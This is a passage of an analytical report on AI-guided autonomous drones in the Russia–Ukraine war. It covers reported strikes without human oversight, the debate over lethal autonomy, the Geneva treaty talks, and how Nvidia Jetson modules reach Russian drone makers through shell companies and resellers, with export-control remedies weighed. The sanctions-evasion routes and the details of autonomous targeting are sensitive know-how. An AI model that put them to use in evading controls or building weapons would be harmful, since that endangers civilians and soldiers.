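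The broad version conflicts with a report that New Scientist had published in June. According to that report, Ukrainian forces tested drones around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, and the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after someone switched them to "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat, "if confirmed". Tyson, a news editor at Tom's Hardware, says there were ten drones and attributes the confirmation to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry.

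The evidence for the Ukrainian test is the word of someone on the side that carried it out, who would know what happened but may have a product to promote. The Zaporizhzhia findings are based on physical evidence, but the side that was attacked holds it. In an older possible case, a United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode.

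Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. Meduza reports that the tests are taking place in occupied Crimea, with no known deaths. Litnarovych writes in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media that, according to the pro-war Russian channel Dva Mayora, new Ukrainian drones home in on facial outlines and body heat. Nobody has independently verified the channel's claim.

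### Why limits on hardware are not enough

The same Orin board, which costs a few hundred dollars, can help a pilot hold a target or replace the pilot, depending on the software and whether the drone has a working link. Removing the pilot simplifies the aircraft, because it no longer needs a control radio or a trained person within range. Limits on hardware could make such drones scarcer or worse, but they cannot by themselves keep a person in control. A limit on chip speed strict enough to cover the Orin would also cover ordinary gaming laptops.

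A rule on human control would regulate the right thing, but it would be hard to verify. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the target categories only because Russia had left the module unencrypted. Encryption is standard on commercial computers, so investigators may be able to identify only a camera and a Jetson in the next wreckage. A government could also fit an antenna, declare that a person confirms every strike, and let the software continue without confirmation whenever the link drops.

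### Arguments over autonomy

A drone that needs no link to a pilot can keep working where jamming would stop a piloted one. It also needs no pilot near the front, and pilots have become prime targets for both armies. Kramer reports that such a drone can be more accurate than one programmed to hit coordinates, since it can correct its aim as it approaches. Some experts argue that weapons should one day be required to carry AI, because a weapon with a camera could in principle recognise a civilian and turn away, which an artillery shell cannot do.

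That argument is persuasive when the weapon is compared with artillery, but much less so when it is compared with a piloted drone, whose operator already sees through its camera. It also assumes that the people who train the weapon want it to spare civilians. The engineers behind the Zaporizhzhia drones trained them to find propane tanks at gas stations, so better recognition makes an attack on civilians more effective.

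The Red Cross and human rights groups oppose weapons that select targets without a human in the loop. They object that a machine would have to judge who is a lawful target, which depends on context as well as appearance. A surrendering soldier may look much like one who is fighting. Responsibility is also hard to assign. An earlier Small Wars Journal article (2026) on the Ukrainian test lists the programmer, the commander who launched the drone and the government that permitted the test as candidates, with no settled way of choosing between them. Staples adds that engineers trained this drone on infrastructure and could train the next one on people.

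Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit where and for how long other autonomous weapons operate, restrict their use around civilians, and might allow them to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, in which drones hunted soldiers, would violate these rules more clearly than the Russian drone's attack. The Russian drone was looking for objects, so the ban on targeting people would not cover it, but a limit to military objects in places without civilians would rule out a city gas station as a target.

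No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, but the ordinary laws of war apply to them and forbid deliberate attacks on civilian objects, whether a pilot or a program does the aiming. If the gas station had no military use, the operators acted unlawfully when they chose to send the drone there. A new treaty would add little in such a case. It would matter more where the intended target is lawful and the question is whether a machine may identify it alone.

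### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed the subject formally since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding agreement by 2026. As of 24 October, according to Hindustan Times, 128 countries were due to meet in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate one.

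Russia, Ukraine and the United States all belong to the convention, which decides by consensus, so any of them can block a treaty there. Russia has long held that existing law is sufficient. In December 2024, it was one of three countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 voted in favor.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate without the objectors, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. Ukraine joined the landmine treaty but moved to leave it in 2025 under pressure from the war.

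## How the parts reach Russia and what controls can do

Even if governments cannot agree on a treaty, they can try to keep the parts out of Russia's drone factories. This is difficult because a part is sold several times on the way to Russia, and many of those sales are legal.

### From the maker to the drone factory

Nvidia sells Jetsons through distributors, wholesalers that stock parts from many makers. A distributor may sell to a smaller reseller or to a company that builds the module into a product. Defence Blog reports that the V2U's Jetson Orin came inside a computer from the Chinese company Leetop, which put one more firm between Nvidia and the drone. The parts that end up in Russian drones eventually reach a trader outside the Global Export Control Coalition, the 39 countries that coordinate their restrictions on Russia. The trader sells them to a Russian importer, which sells them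 to the drone maker.

Each company usually checks only its own customer. Nvidia knows its distributor and the distributor knows the reseller, but neither deals with the importer. The trader who ships the goods to Russia knows where they are going and has the least reason to object.

One trace in CAR's report with Hayes shows how little the paperwork can reveal. Investigators found a European company's parts in North Korean missiles that Russia used against Ukraine in 2024. The company had legally exported them to a Hong Kong distributor, and the reported end users were three Chinese wholesalers. Wholesalers resell what they buy, so listing them as end users should have raised a question. One of the three had also taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009.

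Another European manufacturer told CAR that it could not track its relays after sale because they had many civilian uses, were sold through many distributors, carried no serial numbers and could be resold online. The same is true of the Jetson, except that it normally has a serial number.

CAR's 1,500 trace requests covered Iranian and North Korean weapons as well as Russian ones. The resulting investigations spanned hundreds of supply chains, and many led to the same few large distributors. This helps regulators, who can watch a few companies far more easily than hundreds of resellers. Large distributors handle so much of the world's electronics that they would appear in many of these chains even if they were no more careless than other companies.

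The traces also show trade shifting from Europe to China. KB Navis, a Russian company whose satellite-navigation units CAR found in several missiles, stopped buying equipment in Europe immediately after February 2022, while its trade with a Chinese company grew sharply. CAR found no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew of the deals it traced. Hong Kong is convenient for these traders because a company there needs neither a physical office nor a resident owner.

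### Zala's suppliers

Journalists have documented in unusual detail how Zala, the Lancet's maker, buys parts. The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* draws on emails that Ukrainian intelligence hacked and on Russian tax and customs data. It identifies two companies, OMP and Spetstechnotrade, that imported parts for Zala's factories. A Zala employee founded one and an employee's father founded the other, so neither had an obvious connection to a weapons maker.

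Star Rapid Manufacturing, one of OMP's suppliers in China, told the newspaper that OMP had presented itself as independent and had confirmed that the parts were not for military equipment. Star Rapid says it ended the relationship when it learned of the link to Zala and of the sanctions. The company has an obvious reason to say this, but the ownership arrangement makes its account believable.

The Chinese and Hong Kong suppliers that the newspaper lists sold motors, aluminium frames and carbon fibre to Zala's importers. Zala also bought from Russian resellers that had many other customers. One reseller, Hartis DV, had a Hong Kong supplier that describes itself as a distributor of NXP and Xilinx chips. HUR has found both brands in Lancets.

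The closest published link between Nvidia goods and Zala comes from *Who, How and Where Buys Components for the Deadliest Suicide Drones* (Romanovskiy, 2023), an investigation for the independent Russian outlet IStories. After the invasion, an Uzbek company, Mvizion, supplied about $1.8 million worth of products, including Nvidia goods, to ID Solutions, a Moscow firm. ID Solutions in turn sold about $718,000 worth of products to CST, Zala's main legal entity, and $1.1 million worth to another of CST's suppliers.

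The same person owned both Mvizion and ID Solutions, according to Kun.uz's *EU includes Uzbekistan’s Mvizion company in the list of sanctions*. The Tashkent Times reports that Mvizion was registered on 14 June 2022, less than four months after the invasion, with capital of 1 million soums, then less than $100.

The published records do not show which Nvidia products Mvizion shipped or whether ID Solutions passed them on to Zala, and none links a particular shipment to a module from a wreck. The Lancet's Jetson TX2 could have come by this route or could be old stock.

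### The Nvidia trade figures

The Finnish broadcaster Yle published a much larger count on 5 December 2026. Its journalists found in customs data that Russian buyers had acquired at least $108 million worth of Nvidia hardware since February 2022, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Most of it was already under American or EU sanctions when it shipped. The more than 300 sellers were in countries including China, Thailand, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, and nearly 80 of them have appeared on American or EU sanctions lists. Most sellers appear only once in the data. These could include companies set up for a single deal, but also ordinary shops that once sold a few graphics cards to a Russian customer.

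Some of the trade involved EU companies. Petryszyn (2026) reports in *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji* that the Finnish company Luminor supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg firm already under EU sanctions. Luminor's head denies breaking the sanctions. A second Finnish company, Finnlife, handled the transport and customs papers for another delivery to Mayak, although the goods went from Turkey to Russia. Finnlife's owner says the goods were not subject to restrictions.

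Trade data from C4ADS, a security research group in Washington, was reported in July 2024 and showed about $17.6 million in Nvidia goods, including Jetson TX2 systems, reaching Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023. Yle's period includes those five months, so the two totals cannot simply be added. CFHK (2025), a report by a campaign group for freedom in Hong Kong, also uses C4ADS data and describes the city as the hub of a network serving Russia, Iran and North Korea.

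Both totals cover all Nvidia products. At $249 each, 4,000 Jetson developer kits would cost about $1 million, less than 1 per cent of Yle's figure, so Russia could equip thousands of drones without visibly changing the total. The data are good evidence that Nvidia goods can reach Russia by many routes, but they are almost no use for estimating how many Jetsons arrive.

The real total is probably higher than Yle's. In 2024, according to TechSpot, journalists reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers in five months, 998 of them with Nvidia H100 chips. The servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total, so Yle's count must leave out most of them, possibly because the customs records listed them as Dell products. Official figures for other chips have similar gaps. Russian customs recorded a 95 per cent fall in imports of Intel processors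 in 2024, while Rikor, a Russian computer maker, said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 per cent more than in 2023.

Nvidia points to the resale of used Jetsons, which it says it cannot track. It told TechSpot in 2025 that if it found a Jetson distributor violating American export controls, "we will cut off their supply". It did not respond when Yle asked how it keeps its products from reaching Russia.

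The second-hand explanation is reasonable for the old TX2 in the Lancet but weaker for the module in the S-71M missile. The Insider dates that module to March 2025, only seventeen months before HUR announced the find, and HotHardware dates it to October 2025. In that time someone had to sell the module, ship it to Russia and build it into a missile, and Ukraine had to recover it. A first owner could have used it briefly, but it seems more likely that the module was new and passed through several resellers. Nvidia should be able to find out which distributor received it, even if it does not know who had it next.

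### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that controls have had an effect comes from one Kh-69, an air-launched cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered near Kyiv in August 2024. CAR sorted 466 of its parts by year of production. Russian companies had made 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021, 90 per cent of those dated 2023 and 94 per cent of those dated 2024.

These are not shares of the whole missile, of which slightly less than half was Russian. Russian parts from 2023 alone made up 45 per cent of the sample, or about 210 parts. If those were 90 per cent of that year's parts, only about 23 foreign parts dated from 2023. The missile had roughly 240 foreign parts, so the great majority of them were older. The factory seems to have switched to Russian parts where possible and used up old foreign stock for the rest.

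Delivery times may explain part of the shift. Imported parts take longer to arrive, especially through intermediaries, so the newest parts in any Russian missile would tend to be Russian. The delay probably does not explain all of the shift, since the factory assembled this missile between April and June 2024 and had months to receive parts made in 2023. However, one missile is not enough evidence of a national trend.

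The shift to Russian-made parts is much smaller in drones. In CAR's sample of weapons recovered up to April 2025, Russian companies had made 36 per cent of the parts in missiles but only 7 per cent of those in drones. New Western parts also continue to arrive. The Kyiv Independent obtained HUR files showing that some of the foreign components in Geran-2s dated from 2024 and 2025. CyNews' *Made in the EU, Dropped on Kyiv* counts 672 shipments of sanctioned parts to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025, all made by European brands whose parts have been found in the Geran-2. The shipments came from 178 companies, which averaged fewer than four each.

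IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* goes further and argues that Russian production has made the Geran more dependent on foreign technology. It reports 294 foreign components in Geran-2s from the main factory, at Alabuga, compared with 112 in those from another plant. However, these figures don't show what share of the components is foreign, and newer Gerans carry more electronics of every kind. The article's other evidence is stronger. Infineon has added "No Russia" terms to its contracts, yet Ukrainian intelligence found an Infineon transistor made in 2024 in a Geran-2.

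The Shahed's growing share of Chinese parts may be a sign that controls are working, if those parts are worse or more expensive than the Western ones. Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) describes Chinese antennas in Shahed debris labelled for "grain combine harvesters", probably to get them past Chinese customs, since Chinese law forbids dual-use exports to military users. In this case the change of supplier did not make the drone worse, because the antennas on newer Gerans resist jamming better than the originals did.

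An American export-control expert told Romanovskiy that buying through intermediaries is "more difficult and costly", but gave no figures. *How Western Tech Entered Russia's Drone-Production Pipeline, Before and After the Invasion* (Kiyan and Bacic, 2025) follows SMT-Aylogik, a supplier to the maker of the Orlan reconnaissance drone. After the invasion, SMT-Aylogik lost all but one of its direct German trade partners and found new ones in China, Turkey and India. Its trade shrank when the United States sanctioned it in May 2023, but a smaller group of Asian companies kept supplying it with Western-brand parts.

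A Russian website that tracks losses listed 629 video-confirmed Lancet attacks in the first ten months of 2023 and 1,654 in the same months of 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent. The increase shows that controls failed to stop the Lancet's manufacturer, which depends heavily on imports, though its output might have grown even faster without them.

Controls probably matter least for a part like the Jetson. A drone needs only one, and even at three times its list price, the cheapest kit would cost less than $750, a small fraction of the price of a Geran. Chinese companies also sell small AI computers, which Russia could use if Jetsons became scarce. Russian engineers would have to adapt their software, which would delay them but be unlikely to stop them.

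### Remedies

CAR's finding about large distributors suggests making them responsible for checking who their customers sell to. A distributor can notice an order that makes no sense, such as a newly registered trading company asking for several hundred robot computers. But Hayes points out that the manufacturer often has the information needed to spot a suspicious purchase, and that a distributor's direct customer is typically another distributor. Thorough checks are also expensive for companies selling small quantities of cheap parts. A sensible rule would therefore apply above a certain order size and require manufacturers to share warnings with distributors. Buyers could split their orders to stay below that size, although doing so would slow them down.

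Agiya Zagrebelska, a Ukrainian sanctions expert, wants governments to investigate and fine manufacturers. She told the Kyiv Independent that manufacturers look only at the first buyer because nobody punishes them for ignoring later ones, and called this "willful blindness". Fines would give manufacturers a reason to look further, but a manufacturer may have asked the right questions and received false answers, as Star Rapid says it did. Fines are easier to justify when traces repeatedly lead to the same distributor and the manufacturer keeps supplying it.

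Hayes prefers stronger end-use controls, which require a licence based on what the buyer will do with the goods. British law already has such controls for unlisted goods, but they apply only when the exporter knows of a forbidden use or the government has warned of one. Hayes would extend them to cases where the exporter has reason to suspect a forbidden use, apply them to both listed and unlisted goods, and start with drone parts. This approach suits a product like the Jetson, which also has civilian uses, such as in warehouse robots. Hayes concedes that it would not affect parts made outside the participating countries. American law already covers re-exports of Jetsons from third countries, so the gap there is mainly in enforcement, because American officials cannot easily inspect a reseller in Shenzhen.

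Governments also sanction the intermediaries, but slowly. The United States sanctioned Mvizion in November 2023, seventeen months after it was registered. *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, found that 38 per cent of the supplier companies it examined were founded after the invasion. An owner can quickly replace a company worth $100. Some companies keep trading even after they are sanctioned. A Turkish supplier of SMT-Aylogik went on shipping for about three months after the United States sanctioned it. Sanctions do more harm to an established distributor, which has bank accounts and Western suppliers to lose.

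Serial-number tracing looks like the cheapest improvement for the Jetson. Nvidia could record which distributor received each module, and distributors could record the next buyer. When HUR published a serial number, Nvidia could follow the module to the last company that kept honest records. A single trace might lead only to a second-hand shop, after the drone had already flown, but twenty traces ending at the same reseller would be much harder to dismiss as coincidence. Someone could remove the label, and privacy law may limit what sellers can record about individual hobbyists, but neither is a good reason not to trace the serial numbers HUR already has.

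Location checks built into chips are a more ambitious idea. The chip answers a coded message from a trusted server, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within about 1,000 km. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed location checks for advanced AI chips. Jetson modules are poorly suited to these checks because many could not be shut down for missing one. Robots on farms and in mines, for example, may spend weeks without a connection. A module that kept working after missed checks would also work in a drone with no antenna, like the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia.

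### What carries over to data-centre chips

Smugglers of large AI chips use many of the same methods as smugglers of Jetson modules, including false end users and resellers who ask no questions. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports on smuggling to both China and Russia, and TechSpot notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has now admitted that its chips reach China this way. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus found shell companies had been moving H100s and H200s to Russia through China.

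The servers from India cost about $270,000 each on average, as much as a thousand Jetson kits. A server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kg and needs a building with high-capacity power and cooling, whereas a Jetson fits in an envelope. Because the servers are so few and so expensive, a manufacturer can check every large buyer and inspect the servers later. Location checks are also more practical for a server, which stays in one place and is nearly always online.

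The Indian server shipments were legal under India's trade rules, and the servers' size and price did not prevent them. Size and price did make the shipments easy to count. Journalists could report how many servers were shipped and how many had H100s, but nobody can give such figures for the Jetsons in Russia. A large order also carries more legal risk for a seller within reach of American prosecutors. RBC-Ukraine reports that when Chinese intermediaries ran short of stock and turned to an American IT company, the company refused because of the risk of criminal charges.

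Leaks also do less damage with data-centre chips. A company training a frontier model needs thousands of them working together, so controls that stop most shipments can still hold it back. A drone maker needs one Jetson per drone, so each module that gets through is immediately useful.

The American rule of November 2026 targets remote rental, which is a problem only for data-centre chips. A drone needs its computer on board, so controlling the Jetson still means controlling shipments of the module.
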